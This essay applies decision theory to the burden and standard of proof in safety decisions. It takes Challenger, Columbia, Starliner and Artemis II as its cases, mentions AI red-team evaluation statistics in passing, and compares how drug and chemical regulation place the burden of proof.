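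The range is narrower when the standard of proof is lower. If both agencies asked only which answer was more likely, they would disagree only at exactly fifty-fifty, and the burden of proof would only break ties. The burden would settle nearly every case if they required proof "beyond a shadow of a doubt". *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) formally models this effect, showing that giving one side the burden can produce a single outcome where conflicting arguments would otherwise stay undecided. Which side should carry the burden depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

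### A rule for stopping

The choice between launching and waiting depends on four quantities:

- **q** is the chance that the suspected danger is real.
- **r** is the extra risk of losing the vehicle if it is.
- **L** is the cost of a loss.
- **D** is the cost of a delay.

Launching adds an expected loss of q × r × L, while waiting adds a loss of D. So it is right to stop when q is greater than D / (r × L). This assumes that the delay removes the extra risk, as waiting for a warm day would have done. The ordinary risks of spaceflight are left out of the comparison because the crew faces them whenever it flies.

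For Challenger, r was about 0.11 if we use Dalal and colleagues' estimates of a 13 percent chance of catastrophe at 31°F and 2 percent at 60°F. Suppose, for illustration, that D is a thousandth of L, so NASA would accept a thousand delays to save one shuttle and its crew. The threshold is then 0.001 / 0.11, or about 0.9 percent, so stopping was right if there was more than about a 1 in 110 chance that Boisjoly's suspicion was correct.

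We can also work backwards from a manager's standard of proof to the value of D it implies. A manager who won't stop without 95 percent proof of danger is acting as if D were 0.95 × 0.11 × L, or as if one delay were about a tenth as bad as losing the shuttle and crew. By that measure, the mission's four earlier delays would together have been two-fifths as bad as that loss, but nobody at NASA treated a delay for crosswinds as a disaster on that scale.

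A standard of 95 percent certainty that the launch is safe is also too lax. It leaves a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and the expected loss from launching, 0.05 × 0.11 × L, is then five and a half times the cost of the delay. A manager would need to be about 99.1 percent sure to justify launching.

The answer depends heavily on r. If the cold added only 1 percentage point of risk, the threshold would rise to 10 percent. I think the engineers' case meets that threshold too, because even the fax recommending launch said that the rings would be harder and slower to seal. But a manager who sincerely trusted the backup ring might have put q × r at 1 in 100,000, and by this rule he would have been right to launch. The rule can't correct overconfidence, but it shows how much confidence a launch requires.

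### Where high standards come from

Standards of 95 percent or more make sense where a false alarm is the worse mistake, as in a criminal trial. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) turns this into a formula, drawing on the judge Richard Posner's economic analysis of law. If a correct conviction does good R and a wrongful one does harm W, a juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above W / (R + W). If W is ten times R, in the spirit of the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person, the threshold is about 91 percent. If they are equal, it is 50 percent, the usual standard in civil suits.

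Scientists have a similar reason to demand strong evidence before rejecting a theory. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives the general rule of weighting the probability of each hypothesis by the harm of wrongly rejecting it, and assumes that refuting a valid theory does much more harm than failing to reject an invalid one. That assumption is sensible for a scientific journal, but an engineer who applies the same standard to a launch puts the crew at risk by presuming that the joint works until strong evidence shows otherwise.

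One reply is that the losses from each mistake are often too uncertain to calculate. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) shows how to choose a threshold that minimizes expected loss, but calls the loss from falsely concluding that the globe is warming intractable, and suggests it is reasonable just to keep false positives rare. The difficulty is real, but a conventional threshold still gives the two mistakes relative weights. Those weights are just harder to see, so someone can value a delay at a tenth of a shuttle without meaning to.

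In *Burden of Proof*, the law professor Kaplow (2012) criticizes the legal standards on similar grounds. He argues that when a tribunal has to permit or forbid some future activity, the right threshold depends on how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and how the harm avoided compares with the benefit given up. The usual standards leave out this last comparison. If an activity could do great harm, even a low probability of harm can justify forbidding it. An examiner should therefore want much more assurance from someone who will drive a truck of hazardous chemicals than from an ordinary driver.

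He also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a high standard, since multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change the balance. The same reasoning rebuts part of Mulloy's complaint that a 53°F limit would hold up many launches. Over twenty cold mornings, waiting would cause twenty times the delay, but launching would carry twenty times the expected loss. The complaint counts against the limit only if each extra delay does more harm than the last, which it might on a schedule of 24 launches a year.

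In Kaplow's analysis of future conduct, the default doesn't matter if the threshold already reflects the consequences. The decision-maker estimates the probability, compares it with the threshold and acts, regardless of which side had to make its case first. This limits how much we can blame on the burden of proof. It decides so many real cases because people combine it with a demanding standard taken from another setting.

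### When launching is right

With r at 0.11, the threshold for stopping changes a great deal with the cost of delay.

| Cost of one delay | Stop if the chance that the danger is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| L/10,000 | 0.09% |
| L/1,000 | 0.9% |
| L/100 | 9% |
| L/20 | 45% |
| L/10 | 91% |
| L/9 or more | Never stop |

Someone who thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that the cold was dangerous should stop the launch if a delay is a thousandth as bad as losing a shuttle, and go ahead if it is a hundredth as bad. A delay can be that bad if it makes a probe miss its launch window for Jupiter, because the next one is about 13 months later.

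When a precaution is cheap, it makes sense to act on a danger that has never hurt anyone. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes an airliner whose flaps and slats sometimes dropped on one side in flight because of rare maintenance errors. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. Her team calculated how likely it was to happen during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure without requiring proof that a plane would crash.

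In the most extreme cases, stopping can kill people. Suppose a rescue helicopter with a crew of four is about to collect a patient who will survive if it gets through but has a 40 percent chance of dying if it doesn't. A mechanic suspects a fault that would add an 11 percent risk of a fatal crash. A crash would kill the crew and leave the patient with that 40 percent chance of dying, so L is 4.4 lives and D is 0.4. The crew should stay on the ground only if the fault is more than about 83 percent likely. It is reasonable to require strong evidence of danger in this case, even though lives are at stake on both sides.

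### What 24 safe flights could show

Under the illustrative figures, Marshall's managers needed to be about 99 percent sure that the cold was harmless. Much of their confidence came from 24 flights without a loss, which is weaker evidence than it sounds.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no trouble with it. For 24 flights, the limit is 11.7 percent. A shuttle program that lost a vehicle on nearly one flight in eight would still have a 5 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

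*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends a quick approximation, the rule of 3, to people who monitor the safety of medicines. Dividing three by the number of trials gives 12.5 percent for the shuttle, which is close enough to the exact figure.

The 11.7 percent limit is too low for Challenger's launch because the formula treats all flights as alike. Only four flights had launched with their joints at 63°F or below, and four flights without a loss are consistent with a loss rate as high as 53 percent. None had launched with joints below 53°F, so the flight record sets no limit on the loss rate for a launch as cold as Challenger's. Anyone who claimed to know that such a launch was safe had to rely on an argument about how the joint worked.

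NASA would have needed many more flights to show that the shuttle was as safe as its managers believed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of trials without a failure needed at 95 percent confidence: 29 to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure to show that the shuttle's failure rate was below its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At 24 launches a year, that would take about 12,500 years.

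A clean record is still some evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it is under two different failure rates. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful answers, that is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but weak evidence against one that occurs once in 1,000. By the same method, the shuttle's 24 safe flights were about ten times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 10. So NASA had reason to think that the shuttle was not extremely dangerous.

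The early shuttle was probably much more dangerous than its record suggested. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of the early missions. The risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. A news report on the work, quoted by collectSPACE, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 on each of the sixteen flights up to and including Challenger's last. At that level of risk, a vehicle has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving 24 flights, so NASA had been lucky, and its successful flights looked like evidence that the shuttle was safe.

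These estimates benefit from hindsight, which may be what makes them most useful. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) recalculated the risk without what engineers had learned from the two shuttle accidents. They found that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted. A manager who estimates risk only from known problems should therefore expect the estimate to be too low.

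### What a delay buys

If NASA delayed a launch, it could still launch the next day, but it could not undo the loss of a shuttle. Economists call part of this difference *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that could be cleared for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information that nobody has studied. Once the forest is cleared, it can't be saved, so only waiting keeps both choices open. A comparison of average costs and benefits that ignores the option to wait will therefore be too favorable to clearing.

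A similar calculation applies to a suspected fault in a rocket. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, r is again 0.11, and the only remedy is a repair costing 0.02 L. Launching immediately has an expected cost of 0.011 L, so it looks better than making the repair. But suppose a delay costing 0.001 L would allow a test that shows for certain whether the danger is real. NASA could then make the repair only if necessary, and the expected cost would be 0.001 L plus a tenth of 0.02 L, or 0.003 L. This is much lower than the expected cost of either launching or repairing immediately.

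A delay can be worthwhile if it removes a danger, even if nobody learns anything about it. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, and Mason gave this reason for not waiting a day. But as Kutyna pointed out, the next day would have been warmer.

Waiting can also do harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where the planet keeps warming while governments wait for better science. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds the same difficulty with pausing AI development. A pause avoids the danger of building a more capable model, but the existing models remain dangerous and in use. The extra time is worth having only if researchers use it to make the technology safer.

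Some things are hard to learn without going ahead. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the benefits of a technology, from learning by doing, which may expand a dangerous technology irreversibly. Holding back keeps open the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. The shuttle program had learned about cold by doing, on mission 51-C, which a more cautious agency might never have launched. That flight was a near miss, and the program's mistake was failing to use what it had learned from it.

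The burden of proof affects how quickly people collect missing data. Boisjoly had been asking for temperature data for months. When the shuttle flies unless someone proves it dangerous, the people who want to launch have little reason to hurry the tests, because missing data help their case. Requiring them to prove it safe gives them a reason to run the tests, since they can't launch without the data. I find this a better argument than the arithmetic alone for putting the burden on Marshall and Thiokol, because they controlled the money, the hardware and the records.

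### The price of false alarms

A threshold of 0.9 percent would produce many false alarms. At that level, about 109 suspicions in 110 are mistaken, and even a correct one would lead to a loss only 11 percent of the time. NASA would stop about a thousand launches to save one shuttle. We accepted that ratio when we set D at a thousandth of L, but it would not seem worthwhile to the people stopping the launches. After 300 needless delays, someone would reasonably question the engineers' competence.

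Even a correct warning usually looks like a false alarm. If Boisjoly was right about the cold, about eight in nine delays would still have prevented no accident. Nobody would have known which delay did prevent one, because a shuttle that waits for a warm afternoon and flies safely looks much the same whether or not it needed to wait. Paté-Cornell says of warning systems that we know when we have failed, but often not when we have succeeded.

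The cost of delay also grows when many people can stop a launch. Suppose ten independent reviewers each find a reason to object on one day in five. All ten would be satisfied on only about 11 percent of days, so an average launch would be delayed about eight times. If each delay costs a thousandth of L, the cost of losing a shuttle and crew, the delays would cost about 0.8 percent of L per flight. The reviewers would be worth that cost if they cut the risk of a loss by more than 0.8 percentage points, which was possible if the risk was really 1 in 10, but not if the shuttle was already as safe as NASA's managers believed.

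People respond to false alarms by ignoring later ones. Paté-Cornell compares choosing a threshold for warnings to setting a smoke detector. If it is too sensitive, people switch it off, and if it isn't sensitive enough, they have too little time to get out. A false alarm can also hurt people directly, as when a mistaken terrorism warning causes a mass evacuation. For these reasons the best threshold is probably somewhat higher than the simple rule implies, since D should include the damage that each false alarm does to the next warning. Technical analysis alone can't set the threshold, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real danger.

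A low threshold also changes who objects, and why. If a 1 percent doubt is enough to stop a launch, a contractor who is behind schedule can gain time by claiming to have a doubt, and a nervous engineer can avoid blame by objecting to everything. Kaplow points out that the standard of proof in court similarly affects which cases people bring. He thinks a very tough standard may be best where a government might prosecute its political opponents, but adds that it is hard to know in advance which cases those are. A higher threshold for stopping a launch would likewise keep out some honest objections along with the cynical ones.

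In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. If one kind of error would be worse than the other, he argues, the two sides need not meet the same burden of proof. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. Price applies the principle to both Challenger and AI.

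Price also considers the objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, that a big enough imagined disaster would justify forbidding almost anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related complaint about precaution, that inaction has dangers too. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. I think that reply is incomplete, since experts disagree and some have interests of their own. But Pascal's mugging is a weak objection for a shuttle launch, where L is large but limited. A worry with a one in a million chance of being right would fall far below the 0.9 percent threshold.

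A review board can keep out many frivolous objections by asking for reasons without requiring proof. It might ask objectors to describe how the failure would happen, show some evidence that it could, and say under what condition they would drop the objection. Thiokol's first recommendation would have passed, because Thiokol described a mechanism, cited the soot from 51-C, and set a minimum temperature of 53°F.

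## Columbia, Starliner and Artemis II

In January 2003 NASA engineers suspected that foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia's wing during liftoff. They asked for a photograph of the wing in orbit, a much smaller request than delaying a launch, but managers turned them down. On 1 February Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing Rick Husband, William McCool, Michael Anderson, David Brown, Kalpana Chawla, Laurel Clark and Ilan Ramon.

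The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the shuttle's loss to insulating foam that fell from the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During reentry, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminum frame.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

NASA's design requirements did not allow the external tank to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. Tanks shed such foam from the first flight onward, but because the damaged shuttles landed safely, managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, near the struts that held the orbiter's front end to the tank. Foam had come off that ramp on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, including Columbia's last.

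NASA had a rule that put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying. Once the program classed a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, it had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. In October 2002 a chunk of bipod foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. They thereby avoided a launch constraint like the one Mulloy had to waive before each flight.

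The review before the next flight accepted the foam loss, partly because foam had never endangered a shuttle before. Linda Ham attended that review and later chaired the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight. On the sixth day of the flight she looked up the review's argument and e-mailed her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". According to the Board, she mostly worried that a bad rationale could delay the next launch.

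The Board thought Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was fair only in hindsight, because someone playing that game knows they might be about to die. The Board was probably right about most of NASA's managers, but Ham's e-mail shows that a manager could see that the argument for safety was bad and still believe its conclusion.

### Three requests for a photograph

Analysts spotted the foam strike on film the day after launch. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the analysts' chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, about getting pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military and agreed to look into it.

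Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. A Boeing analyst on the team used a formula called Crater to predict how deeply the foam would have cut into the tiles under the wing. Boeing had checked Crater against test pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece of foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer.

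The front edge of the wing had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. The team used a similar formula for these panels, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and they did no other analysis of the panels.

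They knew all of this depended on where the foam had hit. On 21 January a contractor's manager telephoned to pass on a second request for pictures. The same day Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, sent a third by e-mail, asking his managers, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

By the next morning Hale and another manager had contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. When Ham heard about it, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham explained that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its science experiments.

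A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to assess it. They thought about including a slide on the request in their presentation to managers, but left it out.

On 24 January the team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight but was very uncertain. A manager summarized this aloud at Ham's meeting, and nobody asked a technical question. The flight director had already e-mailed the crew that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask them about it.

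### The Board's finding on the burden of proof

The Board wrote that the engineers were "in the unusual position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe". It repeated in a formal finding that the program's managers had required engineers to show evidence of danger, when the usual rule was to prove safety. The Board's wording is much firmer than that of the Rogers Commission, which wrote that NASA "appeared" to have demanded such proof about the ice.

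A later chapter applies the same description to Challenger. According to the Board, the engineers in both cases had to meet NASA's usual quantitative standard of proof, but "they were asked to prove that it was unsafe to fly". The Board separates the standard of proof from the burden of proof more clearly than Vaughan does in her account of Challenger. The chapter adds little new evidence about 1986, though, because its account of the teleconference comes mostly from the Rogers Commission's record and Vaughan's book.

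The finding is well supported for Columbia. The demand for a "mandatory need" came close to saying "prove it's unsafe", though no manager is on record as using those words. Ham's defenders could reply that the real problem was confusion. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own channels, and Ham said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures. The engineers took the cancellation as a final answer to their request, though it was partly a response to a separate request from Kennedy.

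I think the confusion did so much harm because the people who wanted photographs of the wing had to show that they were needed. If NASA's default had been to take them unless someone showed that they were unnecessary, a misdirected e-mail would have made no difference.

The finding is harder to reconcile with what the engineers themselves concluded. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but didn't send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. By 26 January Boeing's analysts had reassured him, and he wrote that even damage near the landing gear door would not endanger the flight. When the Crater formula predicted a dangerous gouge, his team had looked for reasons to doubt the prediction. If the team had been required to prove the wing safe, it could not have relied on Crater, because the debris was 400 times larger than anything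 used to test the formula.

The managers had been warned in writing. On 22 January, Ham asked whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle's integration office, replied "NO" and said earlier reviews had been unable to rule out a catastrophe. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist, agreed that a large enough piece could do enough damage for heat to burn through the shuttle's skin, but he expected only a few damaged tiles this time. Managers relied on his opinion although he was not an expert on the carbon panels.

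### What a photograph could have changed

A photograph would have taken up some of the military's time and displaced a few hours of experiments, so even a small chance of serious damage should have been enough to justify one. Ham objected that there was no point in looking if nothing could be done. That logic is sound, because information has practical value only if it might change a decision, but nobody had checked whether anything could be done.

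At the Board's request, NASA later studied what it could have tried. In one plan, the astronauts would have patched the wing with scraps of metal and a bag of ice, which NASA rated "high risk". A better plan was to send Atlantis, which was already being prepared for a March launch. Working around the clock, technicians could have had it ready by 10 February. Columbia's crew could have made their air purification canisters last until the 15th by resting as much as possible. Once Atlantis arrived, they would have crossed to it in spacesuits.

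The Board concluded that for a rescue to be possible, managers would have needed to know about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, which was the day NASA canceled the request for pictures. Pictures taken in answer to Rocha's e-mail would probably have come too late, but Page had made his request on day two. NASA's study also assumed that the pictures would be inconclusive and that an astronaut would have to go outside to inspect the damage. The rescue would have put four more people at risk, because Atlantis would have launched with the same kind of foam on its tank. So the photographs would have given the crew a chance of rescue but would not have guaranteed it.

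### Changing the rules on dissent

After Challenger, NASA reorganized the shuttle program and strengthened its safety offices. The Board found that managers had undone many of these changes over the years, and budget cuts had reduced the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the Challenger teleconference, and those who attended the meetings about Columbia's wing listened and agreed. NASA's most senior safety official heard about the request for pictures and deferred to the shuttle's managers.

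After Columbia, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center whose specialists did not work for the programs they reviewed. It also gave engineers a formal way to take dissenting opinions to higher management. Both changes help an engineer like Rocha only if he is willing to object.

The Board also recommended photographing every shuttle in orbit and inspecting its heat shield early in every mission. I think this was the better protection because it made checking the default. When the shuttle returned to service in 2005, crews inspected the heat shield routinely, without anyone having to show a mandatory need.

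### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts there, and SpaceX's Crew Dragon had been doing so since 2020. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

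NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and in orbit. They found that a Teflon part swelled when hot and blocked propellant flow, but they could not tell how much use would make a thruster fail. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official, as saying that "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" on the way home. Robert Lund had given almost the same reason against launching Challenger below 53°F. Marshall's managers rejected it in 1986, but in August 2024 NASA's leaders accepted it and decided to bring Starliner back empty. The crew came home on a Crew Dragon the following March.

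From the outside, this looked like a system working as it should. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, had talked about "combating organizational silence" and said hearing everyone out might slow the decision. Steve Stich, who managed the program, described the final discussions as tense but not heated, and officials said the decision was unanimous.

An independent investigation, based on 66 interviews, gave a less flattering account in a 312-page report that NASA released in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others described yelling in meetings, and one said arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

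It is less clear how many people felt this way, or whether any manager told them to prove the danger. But their complaint fits what NASA's outside safety panel heard. The news report *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, as saying many staff believed "the sole objective" was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

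NASA was under a lot of pressure to use Starliner. Michigan Public reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions.

### Why NASA could keep the crew off

Starliner's crew were already safe on the space station, so there was little harm in waiting. NASA could spend the summer running tests, while Thiokol had only one evening. Columbia's crew could also have waited, but only until their air ran out.

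NASA could also bring Wilmore and Williams home on a Crew Dragon, and it took Zena Cardman and Stephanie Wilson off the next flight to free up seats. This was hard on Cardman and Wilson, and Wilmore and Williams spent months longer in space than planned, but nobody had to risk their life to avoid Starliner. With seats available, NASA's leaders only had to decide whether Starliner was as safe as the alternative, without settling the argument about the thrusters.

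However, having a second spacecraft cannot be the whole explanation, because Crew Dragon was also available when NASA launched Starliner with a crew. Starliner's thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might exceed their qualified temperature limits. The investigators found that NASA accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

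By August the evidence was also harder to dismiss, because five thrusters had failed with people aboard. The agency's leaders, who had less invested in Starliner, were now making the decision instead of the program's managers. Ham's team had decided about Columbia without taking the question to that level, as Mulloy and Reinartz had before Challenger. Isaacman still thought that senior leaders had stepped in too little and too late, which suggests that the decision to stop was closer than the unanimous vote implied.

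Starliner landed safely in September, but one safe landing did not show that NASA had been wrong to leave the crew behind. Stich said that although it was hard to watch the landing succeed without them, NASA had made the right decision because it lacked confidence in the thrusters.

The return also came closer to failure than it appeared. One of the crew capsule's own thrusters, which were a different design, failed. NASA said at the time that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. The 2026 report adds that this backup was the only one left for control in that direction, and that losing it would have killed any crew aboard.

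In February 2026 NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category is broad, covering any accident costing more than $2 million as well as the loss of a shuttle. But the safety panel argued that declaring a mishap in 2024 would have made it clearer who was responsible for the decision. In SpaceNews, Foust quotes Isaacman as saying that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the choice not to declare one. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" without giving details. According to Aerospace America, engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures.

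### Artemis II's heat shield

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 with no second spacecraft to bring them home. The dispute over the Orion capsule's heat shield had begun with Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in 2022. The shield is designed to char and wear away, but on that flight charred material broke off in more than a hundred places.

NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the Artemis I heat shield because parts of the material were not porous enough to let it out, and that the pressure had cracked the outer layer. They kept the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to limit the cracking. They also said that a crew aboard Artemis I would have been safe.

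Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, objected publicly, arguing that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it and was reasoning as it had before both shuttle accidents. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him to question the engineers in person. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts about the shield, came away reassured, but Camarda did not. According to Foust, Isaacman said the next month that he had sent "second and third and fourth sets of eyes" to review preparations for the mission.

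NASA answered these objections much more fully than it had answered Columbia's engineers. It offered a cause, tests to support it and a change to the flight plan, so it had at least accepted that it needed to make a case for safety. Camarda objected to the standard of proof. No Orion had flown the new path, and the first to do so would carry a crew. NASA could have flown it without a crew first, but only with a long delay.

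The crew returned safely, but that is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose Camarda's view implied a 1 in 20 chance of disaster and NASA's implied 1 in 1,000. A safe return was then 95 percent likely if Camarda was right and 99.9 percent likely if NASA was. Someone who gave the two views equal odds before the flight should now be about 51 percent confident in NASA's.

The shield's condition is better evidence about NASA's explanation than a safe landing, because a crew can survive serious unexpected damage, as the shuttle's crews did for years. If the explanation is right, NASA's engineers should be able to predict roughly where and how badly the shield will crack on the new path. Damage that matches a prediction made before the flight would count against Camarda's main objection, while an unexpected pattern would support it even if the crew landed safely. Neither result would settle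 whether NASA had enough evidence when it decided to fly, since that depends on what it knew at the time.

### Comparing the three decisions

| | Columbia, 2003 | Starliner's return, 2024 | Artemis II, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | No photographs unless someone showed a mandatory need | Crew return on Starliner, according to many staff | Fly with the existing shield once NASA had explained the damage |
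| **Evidence of danger** | Film of a large strike and a formula used far outside its tested range | Five failed thrusters and a partly understood cause | Missing material on Artemis I and a disputed explanation |
| **Alternative** | A possible rescue that nobody looked into | Seats on a Crew Dragon | A long delay for a new shield or another test |
| **Decision** | No photographs | Crew stayed off | Crew flew |
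| **Outcome** | Seven deaths | Safe landing, empty | Safe return |

The burden of proof explains the Columbia decision best. The engineers could not meet it without the pictures they were asking for, which would have taken little effort to get. With Starliner, some engineers felt the same burden, but their side won because NASA's leaders eventually treated uncertainty as a reason to keep the crew off the spacecraft. With Artemis II, both sides agreed that NASA had to show that the heat shield was safe, but they disagreed about whether it had.

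Doubt is easier to accept as a reason to stop when there is an alternative, and NASA's alternatives may be more limited next time. Ars Technica's *A "disaster waiting to happen"?* (2026) reported in July that industry officials were worried about the availability of Crew Dragon, and that Boeing had still not completed a successful crewed test flight. If a Crew Dragon develops a fault at the station while Starliner is grounded, NASA may have to decide whether to trust the damaged capsule without a second American spacecraft to send.

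## Rules in aviation, medicine and chemicals on who must prove what

NASA's rules put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, but its managers applied those rules to their own program. In medicine, chemicals and civil aviation, an outside regulator decides, and the law usually determines what happens if neither side proves its case. The United States chose opposite defaults for medicines and chemicals.

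| | If nobody proves anything | Who must prove what | Standard of proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New medicine, US since 1962** | It stays off the market | The maker: that it is safe and works | Well-controlled trials | Food and Drug Administration |
| **Existing chemical, US 1976–2016** | It stays on the market | The regulator: that the risk is unreasonable and no milder rule would do | Substantial evidence | Environmental Protection Agency, subject to the courts |
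| **New airliner** | It doesn't fly | The maker: that it meets the safety rules | Detailed written requirements | The national aviation regulator |
| **Airliner in service** | It keeps flying | The regulator: that there is reason to ground it | Largely the regulator's judgment | Each country's regulator |

### Medicines

A 1938 law required American drug makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety data were thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She could not have proved that thalidomide damaged fetuses, because nobody yet knew that it did. Its German maker withdrew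 it in November 1961, after it had injured thousands of babies in other countries. It had never gone on general sale in the United States.

In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approvals and required makers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. This was an odd response to thalidomide, an effective sedative that a stubborn reviewer had already kept off the US market under the old safety rule. The FDA also applied the new requirement to the drugs it had let through since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest undecided. Some of the 1,051 may have worked, since a drug failed if nobody could produce good evidence for it.

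The law also delayed good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But introductions had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in Britain, so the law probably caused only part of the drop.

Doctors in Britain could prescribe the heart drug practolol when doctors in the United States could not, and the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Similar drugs do prevent deaths after heart attacks, so waiting did harm American patients, but it also allowed time for practolol's dangers to be discovered before they could be prescribed it.

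In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug makers fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals without changing who had to prove what. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Much of the harm from delay had therefore come from slow reviews, not from requiring proof from drug makers.

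How strong the proof must be is a separate question from who must provide it. A useless drug typically has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 what that chance should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They got 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. As with the rule for stopping a launch, the right threshold depends on the harm done by waiting, which is greater for a dying patient than for a shuttle that can launch on a warmer day.

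### Chemicals

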